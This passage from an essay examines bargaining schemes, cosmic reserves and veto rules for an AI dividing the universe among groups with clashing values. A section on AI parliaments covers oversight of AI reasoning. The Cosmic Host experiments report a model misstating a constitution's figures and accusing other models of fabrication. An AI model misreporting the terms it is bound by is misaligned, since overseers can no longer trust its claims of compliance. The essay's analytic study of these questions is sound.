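Cosmic preservers' values could depart from linearity in either direction. Someone who believes that altering any lifeless world is wrong may find little comfort in saving 10 per cent of galaxies, and would prefer a real chance that nobody touches anything. Others may mainly want some wild cosmos to survive. Suppose their satisfaction is 0.1 + 0.9√s, where *s* is the share of galaxies left alone. Leaving less than 1 per cent of galaxies alone would then satisfy them as much as the lottery does. The size-weighted Nash deal would leave about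 3 per cent alone, giving them 0.26 and expanders 0.96, more than either gets from the lottery. So a "10 per cent chance" can be treated as "10 per cent of galaxies" only if both sides' values are linear. A designer has to ask them, because the ratings of A, B and C don't show whether they are.

### One large bargain or many small ones

The Nash solution can also change when someone divides a decision into parts, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the problem of small worlds. In their example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to local homeless people or to efforts to reduce extinction risk. She is split equally between a utilitarian theory, which gives much more weight to the donation, and common-sense morality, which gives much more weight to the killing. If the theories bargain over both choices at once, each concedes the choice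 to which it gives less weight. Jenny lets the two die and donates to reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 out of 10 on both theories. If they bargain over each choice separately, neither has anything to trade, and the solution is to toss a coin each time, which gives an average score of zero on both theories.

The same thing happens in the invented population. If the AI had the delegates bargain over Earth separately, expanders would want to convert it and everyone else would want to keep it. With the lottery as the default, no deal could help one side without hurting the other, so Earth would face a 55 per cent chance of conversion. Bargaining over Earth and space together removes that chance. So whoever sets the agenda can matter as much as the delegates.

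Newberry and Ord find a similar dilemma in the moral parliament. If delegates vote on narrow issues one at a time, they can end up with a series of decisions that they all like less than another series they could have chosen. A single vote on everything would avoid this, but nobody could work out its result. Majority preferences in their parliament can also form a cycle. If three equal blocs rank three options in rotating order, two-thirds of the delegates prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Newberry and Ord add that political theorists have not agreed on the best design for a real parliament, so the moral parliament has no accepted model to copy.

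Bargaining does not completely rule out fanaticism either. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a theory with a probability of only 1 per cent can determine the choice if the default outcome is disastrous according to the more probable theory and nearly neutral according to the improbable one. In 2019 they tentatively judged the Nash approach inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choice-worthiness. By 2024 they judged it neither obviously better nor clearly worse.

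### Giving each view a share of the resources

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend bargaining with a different default. They begin with Jane, who wants to give away her fortune and is torn between deworming pills for distant children and local soup kitchens. They think she should divide the money in proportion to her confidence in the theory behind each, as some large philanthropists already do. In their model, each theory has a representative who owns that theory's share of her money and can spend it freely. Representatives may also sign contracts with each other, but only if every party gains.

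A second example shows why contracts help. Jane is now equally torn between total utilitarianism, which favours a charity that helps people have children, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong and favours a charity for contraception. If each theory's representative spends half the money, one charity adds one birth and the other prevents one, so the money achieves nothing on either theory. Mosquito nets have some value on both theories, so the representatives agree to spend everything on nets, which neither would have chosen alone.

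Some choices are indivisible, such as whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory a lottery ticket instead of a share. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that pushing him is wrong would then push him with a probability of 10 per cent. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive, so they offer a second version, in which the person does whatever the lottery would be most likely to select. This works for the trolley case, but in the invented population it would select B and cancel the cosmic preservers' 10 per cent, as the parliament's trick does.

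They also answer the problem of small worlds, arguing that people should bargain over the plans they are able to decide on at the time. Jenny should consider her two choices together because she easily can, but she doesn't have to settle every decision of her life in advance, which nobody could do. This limit is sensible for humans, but by the same reasoning, an AI that could plan the use of a whole galaxy would have to bargain over very large packages. That would help the groups find good trades, though the people concerned might not understand what their delegates had agreed to.

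A default of proportional shares is natural for Jane because the money is hers, but nobody owns the galaxies. Starting the bargaining by assigning 15 per cent of them to cosmic preservers assumes that each living person has a claim to an equal share, which strict totalists and strict cosmic preservers both deny. Still, people who believe in common ownership could accept this default, and it does not depend on who is best able to reach the galaxies. It is less helpful for deciding what happens to Earth, because a share of the planet is of little use to home preservers if their neighbours dismantle the rest.

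### The default outcome decides most of the result

Each of the three options is some group's favourite. If one of them is the default, the group that favours it cannot do better by agreeing to anything else, so it will refuse every offer. The table shows the outcomes under five defaults.

| If the groups fail to agree | Expanders | Home preservers | Cosmic preservers | Result of bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
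| The AI carries out A | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| The AI carries out B | 0.99 | 1 | 0.1 | B |
| The AI carries out C | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | C |
| A lottery by group size | 0.847 | 0.435 | 0.18 | B with a 10% chance of C |
| Each group gets its worst outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | B with a 12% chance of C |

The groups' sizes and ratings are the same in every row, so the designer who sets the default largely determines the outcome, even if the negotiations are fair.

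The case for C is that it resembles the world as it is. People should not have to buy off others to prevent an irreversible change, and an AI that acts for humanity arguably has no mandate until humanity agrees on one. But as a default, C lets 15% of people decide for everyone. C also differs from what would happen if the AI merely stood aside, since companies could keep building rockets without it.

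That suggests using whatever would really happen without an agreement as the default. Between people, unlike between moral theories, there is a fact about what would happen, even if nobody can predict it well. Agreements that ignore it may not last, because a group that could do better alone has a reason to leave. The objection is that this default rewards power. Expanders who could settle everything without anyone's permission would owe the others nothing, and each side would have an incentive to make a failure to agree worse for the others.

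A simpler defence of deliberately making A the default is that groups often fall back on a majority vote when talks fail. That defence is weak when the vote could cost the minority their home. The liberal arguments about reach support B more strongly, since people have a stronger claim to the place where they live than to distant stars. But making B the default means deciding against cosmic preservers before they have said anything.

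The lottery makes influence depend only on numbers and gives every group some chance, so no group has to start bargaining from another group's favourite outcome. But if talks fail, the AI would have to hold a draw with a 55 per cent chance of converting Earth. A designer who would not let the AI hold that draw should not use it as a threat. The lottery also gives every group a reason to increase its numbers, as with the trial colony whose residents all favour expansion.

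Starting from each group's worst outcome avoids that draw, because no single outcome is worst for all three groups. The AI could not carry out this starting point and would use it only as a baseline for measurement. But adding one terrible option to the list can lower a group's starting point and change the deal. As a partial remedy, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring any option if another is better for someone and worse for no one.

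The last two defaults give similar answers for different reasons, and neither starts from any group's favourite. That is some reason to think that a fair bargain in this population would keep the reserve around Earth and concede about a tenth of the rest to cosmic preservers, though that figure depends on invented ratings. More generally, designers should choose the default openly and defend it, instead of presenting it as the absence of a choice.

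### A parliament made of AIs

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, propose a parliament for a different purpose, to keep an advanced AI's reasoning from leading to catastrophe. They are concerned with evolutionary debunking arguments. According to these arguments, natural selection gave us certain values because they helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not the values were true, so we have no good reason to trust them. A capable AI might come across such an argument and abandon values that its designers wanted it to keep. Someone could use one against home preservers, for example, by tracing people's love of familiar landscapes to their ancestors' need for food and shelter.

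Dale and Saad's parliament would consist of AIs that think differently because of their design, training or instructions. Members could only vote, and only the parliament could act, with a high level of agreement such as a majority or a consensus. Otherwise it would do nothing, and its overseers could later update the members to correct mistakes. The idea is that an argument that misleads one member will probably not mislead all of them. If each of three members had an independent 10 per cent chance of accepting a bad argument, all three would accept it only once in a thousand cases. Members built from the same model would be less independent, so the proposal depends heavily on diversity.

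They describe a small test that they did not run. Developers would train three copies of GPT-4, one to answer as a utilitarian, one as a believer in strict moral duties and one as a defender of common sense. The copies would read fabricated evidence that evolution explains why people think early death is bad. They would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, unaware that the person did not exist. The parliament would pass the test if at least one copy voted no.

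This gives objectors some protection against an AI that becomes convinced of totalism and stops deferring, because that AI could not act alone. But seats in Dale and Saad's parliament go to different ways of thinking, not to groups of people, so it guards against error more than unfairness. It also has a default, which stands unless enough members vote to replace it. If members voted as the invented population would, 55 in 100 would prefer A to C, which is doing nothing beyond Earth, and 85 would prefer B to C. A bare majority could approve either A or B. A threshold of 60 or 80 per cent would allow only B, and a threshold of 90 per cent would leave C in place.

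Dale and Saad defend inaction by arguing that mistaken action is usually harder to correct than temporary inaction. They concede that this is false in some settings, such as combat or driving on a motorway. The claim is fairly plausible for Mars, which will still be there in a century, but it becomes less plausible the longer the inaction lasts. A parliament that could never agree would give cosmic preservers everything they want by default. Dale and Saad also warn that members who debate before voting might collude or fall into groupthink, so they suggest that members might vote independently. That would remove the bargaining that helps small groups in the other parliaments.

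### The Cosmic Host experiments

One project, described mainly in *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026), has used a moral parliament to write instructions for language models and tested whether the models follow them. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, and ECL for evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that an agent has reason to cooperate with distant strangers who reason as it does. The project borrows Bostrom's idea of a "cosmic host", a set of advanced civilisations elsewhere whose preferences might amount to norms that our AI should respect. The host is unrelated to cosmic preservers, and its norms, if there are any, could favour expansion or restraint.

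The project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, lists six delegates: a Kantian, a consequentialist, a contractualist, a virtue ethicist, a follower of Japan's Kyoto School of philosophy, and a delegate for the cosmic host. Language models played the delegates and proposed amendments to each of the 37 clauses of a constitution based on an early one from Anthropic. A model then merged the amendments into a single document, assuming either a 10 or a 90 per cent chance that the cosmic host exists.

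Other models read one of these constitutions, or none, and responded to 30 scenarios drawn from science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myth. In each scenario, they chose between putting human welfare first, reducing suffering and following the cosmic host. With no constitution, Gemini 3 Pro chose the host 18 per cent of the time, compared with 3 to 7 per cent for two versions of Claude Opus and 0 to 11 per cent for two versions of GPT-5. The 90 per cent constitution raised Gemini 3 Pro's figure by 17 percentage points, and the 10 per cent constitution lowered it by 15. Claude Opus 4.6 moved by only 3 points, and GPT-5.1 moved slightly away from the host.

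The wording of the constitutions had unexpected effects. Another constitution left out aliens, simulations and human welfare, and kept only abstract reasoning about which policies many agents could adopt together. It moved Gemini 3 Pro further towards the host, by 25 points. In one scenario, the 90 per cent constitution made several models less likely to choose the host, because it also gave strict priority to preventing severe suffering and the models applied that rule first. A single firm rule can therefore outweigh the balance that delegates negotiated elsewhere in a document.

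These results are exploratory. Most figures come from three runs of the 30 scenarios, or 90 answers, so a shift of 3 percentage points is about three answers. Language models wrote both the scenarios and the constitutions. The tested models read the constitutions in their prompts but were not trained on them. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* leaves open whether the models reasoned about the cosmic host or merely picked up on familiar language.

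The experiments provide even less evidence about whether parliaments are fair. The website describes the host's share as a voting weight, but in the procedure described in the write-up, one model reconciles the amendments and no delegate can refuse a bad deal. Nobody measured whether each of the other five delegates got the influence its position deserved. The experiments do show a practical problem for any negotiated settlement. In a panel discussion, Gemini 3 Pro read a constitution that gave the host roughly 10 per cent credence and insisted, in two runs, that the figure was 90 per cent. The other two models quoted the correct passage, and in one run it accused them of inventing a more comfortable document. If the text had been a treaty that left a tenth of the galaxies alone, an AI that misread it that badly could have violated it while believing it was complying.

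## Dividing the territory

A treaty between expanders and preservers could keep a region of the cosmos as it is and let expansion go ahead everywhere else. Space is so large that a region big enough to satisfy many objectors may be a tiny part of what expanders hope to use.

### Keeping one galaxy

Bostrom proposed a division of this kind in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines an AI instructed to do whatever is morally right, and supposes that the right action is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then convert everything within reach into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Everyone alive would probably die, because human brains produce pleasure inefficiently. Bostrom would rather keep a preserve for humanity, perhaps the Milky Way, and convert everything else, which would still leave a hundred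 billion galaxies for hedonium.

His preserve is more for people than for untouched nature. He hopes civilisations will flourish in it for billions of years and that humans and animals will develop into something greater. Someone who wants Mars left alone would still have to argue with everyone else in the preserve.

Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, objects that choosing the preserve affects only the Milky Way, so what happens in other galaxies is irrelevant. The preserve might hold 10²⁴ thriving beings where 10⁴⁵ even happier ones could have lived. Defending this by pointing to the other galaxies would be like excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. Haggstrom shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve but doubts that anyone who gives morality great weight could choose it.

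This is a strong objection to a totalist who is certain of totalism and free to act alone. But expanders who have to deal with other people may have to choose between getting most of the cosmos for certain and gambling on all of it. Suppose the Milky Way contains one five-millionth of the stars they could reach. If insisting on the Milky Way added more than a one-in-five-million chance of losing everything, for example in a war, a strict totalist would do better to give it up. Giving up one galaxy might protect the expanders' hopes for the rest, whereas a murder does nothing to protect the other seven billion people.

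### What a reserve costs

The number of stars that expanders could reach depends on how fast they travel, because the expansion of space carries distant galaxies away. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) estimate that self-replicating probes travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light could reach 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars. *A Map of the Universe* gives about 2 × 10²¹ as the number of stars that a radio signal from Earth could ever pass, assuming about 200 billion stars in the Milky Way. The table uses the lower range and compares it with the ten trillion stars of the Virgo Supercluster. The last column applies Bostrom's higher estimate of 10²⁵ minds per star.

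| Reserve | Share of the supercluster | Share of the stars probes could reach | Minds it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar System | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 10¹⁸ to 1 in 10²⁰ | 10²⁵ |
| Milky Way | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5 million to 1 in 500 million | 2 × 10³⁶ |

A reserve the size of the Solar System would take up only a small share of what expanders could reach, on either count. Reserving the whole galaxy would take a small share only if expanders can travel far beyond the supercluster. People who want to live among the stars themselves, or who want a refuge from disaster on Earth, need stars nearby, and the nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away. A ban on settling the Milky Way would therefore deny them nearly everything they hope for, however small a share of the reachable resources it protected. The smaller reserve avoids most of this loss and still gives home preservers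 what they want.

### The Earth-Cosmos Binary

Baum and Owe's Earth-Cosmos Binary is a plan to preserve Earth's vicinity and optimise the rest of the cosmos. It leaves open where the boundary runs, what to optimise for outside it, and what happens inside it, so people who agree on the general plan could still disagree about all three. A boundary just beyond the Moon would let the AI take Mars apart, while one beyond Neptune would protect Mars. Outside the boundary, an AI that maximised happiness would build a very different cosmos from one that maximised biodiversity.

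The argument about wild animals would continue inside the boundary. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems with all the suffering in them, competing with animal welfarists, who would remove most wild habitats. If each side has a 50 per cent chance of total victory, worth 100 points, each can expect 50 points. But the ecologists may care more about species diversity and large animals than about the number of termites. Letting the welfarists remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, might guarantee each side about 60 points. Tomasik also suggests lifelike robot animals, but these would probably not satisfy people who value wildness itself.

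Baum and Owe's moral argument for the Binary is that it largely satisfies two strong intuitions: that we should make things better where we can, and that replacing humanity would be a terrible loss even if its successors were superior. Earth's inhabitants would also give up little that they have now, since humans have sent only five probes out of the Solar System.

Baum and Owe's political argument is that people might fight over the future of the cosmos, in a world that had about 13,400 nuclear weapons when they wrote. They add that a settlement everyone accepts forces nothing on anyone who takes part, but acknowledge that this fairness is limited because most of those affected do not exist yet and cannot take part.

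Baum and Owe also recommend the Binary as insurance against an AI that optimises for the wrong thing. If people told an AI to maximise happiness and it filled the cosmos with smiley faces, Earth would still have value. The insurance works if the AI respects the boundary. But an AI that misunderstood happiness so badly might misunderstand the boundary too, and they concede that Earth could then be lost.

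Some of their variants divide the cosmos further. One cuts it into sectors that spread outwards from Earth, each optimised for a different group's values. Another leaves unoptimised regions around inhabited planets and other places of special value. In a third, an AI that discovers a better way to optimise uses it only further out, so that it doesn't have to replace the beings it has already created. The second variant would suit Rolston, who wants to protect outstanding places. Cosmic preservers would still lose most of what they care about.

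Smaller preserves also need rules about what people may do in them. In *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?*, Likavčan (2025) criticises the picture of space as a pristine wilderness and argues that conservation is itself a kind of construction. Existing rules for Mars support part of this argument. NASA requires some landing missions to carry fewer than 500,000 bacterial spores, so even careful protection permits a little contamination, and somebody has to decide how much. A galaxy nobody visits needs no such rules, as cosmic preservers can reply, but an AI would still have to keep everyone away from it.

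### Why some values trade well

In the Forethought essay on compromise, MacAskill and Moorhouse put much of their hope for the future in moral trade, an exchange that each side accepts because it makes the world better by its own values. For example, if Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob could start recycling in return for Annie no longer littering, and both would think the world had improved.

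How much two groups can gain from such trades depends on whether their values are linear, like a strict totalist's, or satiable, meaning that limited resources can nearly fulfil them.

Suppose the AI starts by assigning the reachable galaxies to the three groups in the invented population in proportion to their numbers. Limited resources can satisfy the home preservers' values, so they can trade nearly their whole share to the expanders for a secure reserve around Earth. The expanders' share rises from 55 to almost 85 per cent, and the home preservers get almost everything they want.

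Expanders and cosmic preservers cannot help each other in this way if both have linear values. If *s* is the share of galaxies left untouched, cosmic preservers get *s* and expanders get 1 − *s*. The total is always 1, so each side can gain only what the other loses. Tomasik gives the example of one agent that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples. Dividing the resources can spare them the losses of a fight, but is otherwise no better for either than gambling for everything at the same odds.

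Two groups of totalists can have the same problem if they disagree about which experiences are best, because each will want every galaxy for its own kind of mind. They could gain from trade if some kind of mind served both views well, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is unlikely when both groups are very particular about how to use resources.

Because satiable values take few resources to satisfy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a policy principle they call "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. If a value has a little support and no direct opposition, and loses only because satisfying it would use resources, an extremely rich society should set aside the small fraction needed to satisfy it. For example, a state that could give everyone in the world an excellent life for 0.1 per cent of its income should make sure it gives at least that much,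 and whether it gives 1 or 10 per cent matters less.

The wish to keep Earth passes this test easily, because most expanders have nothing against Earth and want only its materials. No small fraction of the cosmos would satisfy people who want every galaxy kept empty, and their wish directly opposes what expanders want to do, so it fails. But the principle would also restrain cosmic preservers if they were in power, since they could leave one galaxy open to people who want to live in space and alter only a minute fraction of the cosmos.

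Moral trade is rare today, even where it looks easy. According to Tomasik, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2008 that charities for and against gun control should take some of the money they would spend cancelling each other out and give it to a cause that both support. Tomasik suspects that this has not caught on because each side overrates its own campaigning and because some donors mainly want to show which side they are on. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to make trade much easier by finding good deals with little effort and writing contracts that nobody can break. This would help sides that distrust each other, but it would not persuade donors who want to be seen opposing the other side.

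### Why the same bargain may fail later

Home preservers can make this exchange because they want little beyond Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that people's demands may change as they grow rich. Someone may care most about things that limited resources can provide, such as a safe home. They may also have a much weaker wish that grows with wealth, such as a wish for more copies of themselves, galaxies to own like collector's items, or larger monuments than a rival has. Once everyone has a safe home, only the weaker wish is left to bargain over.

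Suppose a home preserver gets 100 points from a safe Earth and 1 point from each per cent of the galaxies that her group controls. While Earth is in danger, she will trade a 30 per cent share of the galaxies for its safety, since she gains 100 points and loses 30. If Earth is already safe, the share is still worth 30 points to her, but she no longer needs the expanders' offer of safety. Her values are the same in both cases, but in the second only the galaxies are left to negotiate over, and she values those linearly.

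Wealth may not make people generous enough to solve this problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year. That is roughly 6 per cent of what they would earn at a 5 per cent return.

Expanders therefore have a reason to bargain early. Tomasik also thinks it would be easiest to divide the cosmos before the first probes leave. A message from the edge of the Virgo Supercluster would take 55 million years to reach a congress at its centre, and the decision would take as long to travel back. But home preservers who trade away their share before they know what they will want may regret it, and the deal would bind descendants who never agreed to it. A more cautious treaty could protect Earth immediately and leave the ownership of remote galaxies open. Expanders would get less in return, but they would give up almost nothing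 by leaving Earth alone.

Majorities can also prevent trades. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, warns that a majority might ban whatever a minority values most. It compares this to current bans on psychedelic drugs, which some hedonists might consider among the best goods money can buy. If expanders were the majority, they could similarly ban leaving a galaxy empty as a waste of resources.

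### What could anyone offer cosmic preservers?

The limits of space travel provide a rough check on whether cosmic preservers really have linear values. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that nothing sent from Earth now can ever reach a galaxy more than 16.5 billion light-years away. Fewer than 5 per cent of the galaxies we can observe are closer than that, so if the standard model of cosmic expansion is right, the rest will stay out of reach whatever an AI does. Someone who only wanted plenty of wild cosmos to exist could already be satisfied. Those who still object to expansion must care about each additional galaxy, or think that altering any of them is wrong.

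The AI could let cosmic preservers choose which galaxies to keep. Expanders mostly want large numbers of stars and should not mind much which ones they get. If preservers thought that the finest 15 per cent of galaxies held 30 per cent of the value, first choice would double the value of their share, and no one would lose much. But the strictest cosmic preservers do not think some galaxies matter more than others, so they would gain nothing from choosing.

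Expanders could also offer preservers the most remote galaxies within their reach. About half the volume within Ord's limit lies in the outer fifth of its radius, so this could be a very large reserve. Impatient expanders would lose little by giving it up, because settlers would take billions of years to arrive and might find that aliens had come first. But they would lose little partly because many of these galaxies would stay empty anyway, since the outermost ones can be reached only by light and not by slower probes. Preservers should therefore count only the galaxies that expanders would otherwise have settled.

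A more promising offer is for expanders to use starlight and leave the planets alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that two groups can sometimes share resources if one use satisfies both. Planets catch so little of their star's light that a swarm of collectors could let that light through and lose very little energy. Expanders would get most of the power, and people who care about the planets' canyons and craters would keep them. However, builders might have to take apart asteroids or even a planet to get material for the collectors. This offer could win over people who value landscapes, but not those who want nothing beyond Earth altered.

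Some cosmic preservers may consider untouched worlds sacred. Tomasik cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock suggesting that people become less willing to compromise on such values when offered money, but more willing if the other side also gives up something sacred. Expanders might, for instance, agree never to create beings that suffer, even where such beings would be useful. This would be a real concession, but it would appeal only to cosmic preservers who also care a lot about suffering.

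Preservers who would rather gamble on an untouched cosmos than accept a share of it are even harder to satisfy. Suppose their satisfaction rises with the square of the share preserved. Half the galaxies would then give them 25 per cent of what they want, while an even chance of preserving everything would be worth 50 per cent. Dividing the territory cannot satisfy these people, but the AI can still give them a share because they are entitled to be counted. It should not describe the result as a compromise they have accepted.

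### How much of the Solar System?

In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, Elvis and Milligan (2019) propose that, as long as economic growth remains exponential, people should use no more than one-eighth of the Solar System's exploitable material and leave the rest as wilderness. The limit covers planets, moons, asteroids and comets, but not the Sun. They are mainly concerned that industry in space could run out of resources with no other frontier within reach.

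The proposed limit is one-eighth because exponential growth is easy to underestimate until it is nearly too late. An economy that uses one-eighth of its resources will use a quarter after doubling once, half after doubling twice and everything after doubling three times. One-eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's known reserves, but use would grow a millionfold in only about 20 doublings. Iron use has grown by roughly 3.5 per cent a year since the early Industrial Revolution, doubling every 20 years. If mining in space grew at that rate, it would reach the limit in about 400 years, and people would then have 60 years to stop the growth before they used everything. The table extends the calculation to other rates, including the 30 per cent that some researchers think advanced AI could bring.

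| Annual growth | Doubling time | Time to reach one-eighth | Time left after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 700 years | 105 years |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 400 years | 60 years |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 146 years | 22 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 53 years | 8 years |

Finding more material would not help for long. The Kuiper Belt, a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, may hold ten times as much as the asteroid belt, but at 3.5 per cent growth it would add only about 60 years. The much more distant Oort cloud of comets would add about 80.

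Elvis and Milligan would apply the seven-eighths reserve across many objects rather than to each one, so heavy use in one place could be balanced by restraint in another. They would measure use by surface area on planets and large moons and by mass among most asteroids. Material from Ceres, the largest asteroid, might count double to encourage miners to look elsewhere. This flexibility makes the limit more practical, but it also lets companies argue for whichever measure suits them.

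This principle would give preservers a very large reserve, but they could not rely on keeping it. Elvis and Milligan base the principle on duties to future people rather than on the value of untouched places, and they accept that people could reasonably set it aside if they had a dependable way to stop growth in time. An AI that could enforce caps on mining might provide one. Elvis and Milligan use "wilderness" to mean only places that people visit without exploiting, so some human impact would be allowed.

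The reasoning also doesn't apply to other galaxies. If settlers spread at a constant speed, the volume they fill grows with the cube of time, which is much slower than exponential growth in the long run. If we ignore the expansion of space, they would have settled one-eighth of their final territory after half the time, and would have the other half to change course. On a totalist view, reserving seven-eighths of the galaxies would give up 87.5 per cent of the possible value, and the danger of running out suddenly could not justify that loss.

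### Threats

Negotiation can also leave everyone worse off. One side can commit itself to making the world worse by the other's values unless it gets a concession, rather than offering something the other wants in trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of someone who doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat large numbers of them to extort resources from someone who does. Whether or not the victim gives in, the world is worse by the victim's values than if the two had never met.

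Carrying out even a few threats could ruin an otherwise good future. Suppose 1 per cent of all resources go to carrying out threats, and each unit spent this way does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. The harm then outweighs all the good from the other 99 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people with the best values may be the least willing to threaten anyone, and so may lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat. They have not studied the problem closely, and they note that researchers publish little about it because discussion can encourage threats.

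An AI that divides territory can reduce the incentive to make threats by asking what each group would do if nobody objected. A company that wants to mine a Martian canyon for its ore has an ordinary competing claim. If the company plans a worthless mine there only so that preservers will pay it to stop, the AI should give it nothing. Motives are hard to prove, though, and a determined company could probably find some ore to justify its mine. The AI should also exclude threats from the default outcome it uses to measure each side's gains.

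Baum and Owe's political argument comes uncomfortably close to rewarding threats. If expanders give up territory because objectors might start a war, every group has a reason to look ready to fight, and an armed group will get more than a peaceful one. Tomasik accepts that compromises between rivals depend on their power, even if this seems unfair. An AI acting for humanity as a whole could instead divide territory according to people's claims, if it were strong enough to keep the peace without making concessions to the most dangerous groups.

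### Exaggerated objections

Averaging rewards exaggeration in claims to territory just as it does in ratings. If expanders want no galaxies left alone and the AI averages the two sides' claims, preservers who want 10 per cent left alone can get it by asking for 20. Tomasik describes the same incentive in arguments about facts. If one person thinks the world has 180 countries and another thinks it has 210, it might be best for both to settle on 195. But if only the second person moves to 195 and the group then averages their views, the result is 187.5. Someone who expects the other side not to move therefore has a reason not to move either.

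This incentive penalises easily satisfied people when territory is divided. The earlier bargains for the invented population gave cosmic preservers roughly a tenth of the galaxies, while home preservers, who are twice as numerous, got a reserve around one star. A home preserver might reasonably pretend to care deeply about wild galaxies in order to get a share and sell it to expanders.

The AI could discourage this by forbidding anyone to settle or sell a galaxy it has set aside for preservation, though owners could still exchange one untouched galaxy for another. It could also give everyone the same limited amount of influence. Asking for galaxies would use up some of that influence, so a home preserver who lied to get galaxies she didn't want would have less left to protect Earth.

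Neither rule would stop people from sincerely adopting more demanding values to get more territory. A community that taught its children to accept nothing less than a galaxy would get more territory than a community that taught them to be happy with a valley, and the AI couldn't prevent this by detecting lies, because the children would really hold those values.

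## Vetoes, unanimity and waiting periods

Some disputes cannot be settled by giving each side a share, such as whether to dismantle Earth or, for the strictest cosmic preservers, whether to alter any lifeless world. A scheme needs rules for who can stop a plan in these cases, and for how long.

A veto lets one person or group block a decision. A supermajority rule lets a large enough minority block it, so under a two-thirds rule 34 people in 100 can stop a plan. A constitutional right takes a matter off the agenda. A right can look like a veto, but it protects one definite thing, while someone with a veto can block any plan and charge for consent. Villagers with a right to refuse AI can keep it out of their village. If they had a veto over the whole scheme, they could also block a mine on a moon of Jupiter until somebody paid them.

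### The cost of being overruled and the cost of agreeing

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained how to choose between such rules in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* considers which rule a person should want for a whole class of future decisions, given two kinds of costs. External costs come from decisions that other people make against the person's wishes. These fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero when everyone must. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, plus the value of good bargains that never happen. These rise as more people have to agree, most steeply near unanimity. Every voter can hold out for the entire gain under unanimity, because the others can't turn to someone else as they could under majority rule.

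The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs. Suppose that *k* is the share of people who must agree, the cost of being overruled is 100 × (1 − *k*), and the cost of reaching agreement is 4 ÷ (1 − *k*). The table compares an ordinary decision with one about Earth, where the cost of being overruled is 25 times as high.

| Share who must agree | Ordinary decision | Decision about Earth |
|---|---|---|
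| 50% | 50 + 8 = 58 | 1,250 + 8 = 1,258 |
| 80% | 20 + 20 = 40 | 500 + 20 = 520 |
| 90% | 10 + 40 = 50 | 250 + 40 = 290 |
| 96% | 4 + 100 = 104 | 100 + 100 = 200 |
| 99% | 1 + 400 = 401 | 25 + 400 = 425 |

With these invented numbers, the best threshold is 80 per cent for the ordinary decision and 96 per cent for the decision about Earth. Buchanan and Tullock similarly think people would want near-unanimity for decisions that change established human or property rights, and a lower threshold for most other public business. In a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they describe towns where the owners of a fifth of the nearby property can object to an exception to the zoning rules. The applicant then needs the consent of the other four-fifths, which is much easier to get than everyone's.

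An AI that negotiated on behalf of billions of people could make agreement much easier to reach. If it cut the effort required to a quarter, the best threshold for the ordinary decision would rise from 80 to 90 per cent. Buchanan and Tullock argue in *The Rule of Unanimity* that if this effort were negligible, a rational person would always want unanimity. But faster negotiation does not stop people from holding out for more, and it cannot persuade someone who believes that altering any lifeless world is wrong. Buchanan and Tullock's remedy for holdouts is to break a large decision into small steps, so that nobody gains much by being stubborn at any one step. Deciding about one moon at a time would reduce the gains from holding out, but it would also prevent the trades between issues that made bargaining over Earth and space together so much better than bargaining over Earth alone.

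The theory works best for people who don't know whether they will be in the minority, but everyone in the invented population knows. Expanders would count each blocked settlement as an enormous loss from failing to agree, so they would choose majority rule, while cosmic preservers would choose unanimity. Expanders might accept a higher threshold if they thought about later votes, since a future majority could ban settlement as easily as the present one could approve it.

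### How quickly unanimity becomes impossible

If each of *n* people independently consents with probability *p*, the chance that all of them consent is *pⁿ*. The second column of the table is for a hypothetical plan that almost everyone likes. The third uses 85 per cent, the share of the invented population who would rather settle space and keep Earth than settle nothing.

| People with a veto | Each has a 99% chance of consenting | Each has an 85% chance of consenting |
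|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 85% |
| 10 | 90% | 20% |
| 100 | 37% | 1 in 11 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 23,000 | Practically zero |

If each of eight billion people had a veto and a one-in-a-billion chance of using it, the chance that everyone would consent would be about 1 in 3,000. By contrast, a random panel of 100 people from the invented population would have about a 93 per cent chance of reaching a four-fifths majority for settling space and keeping Earth.

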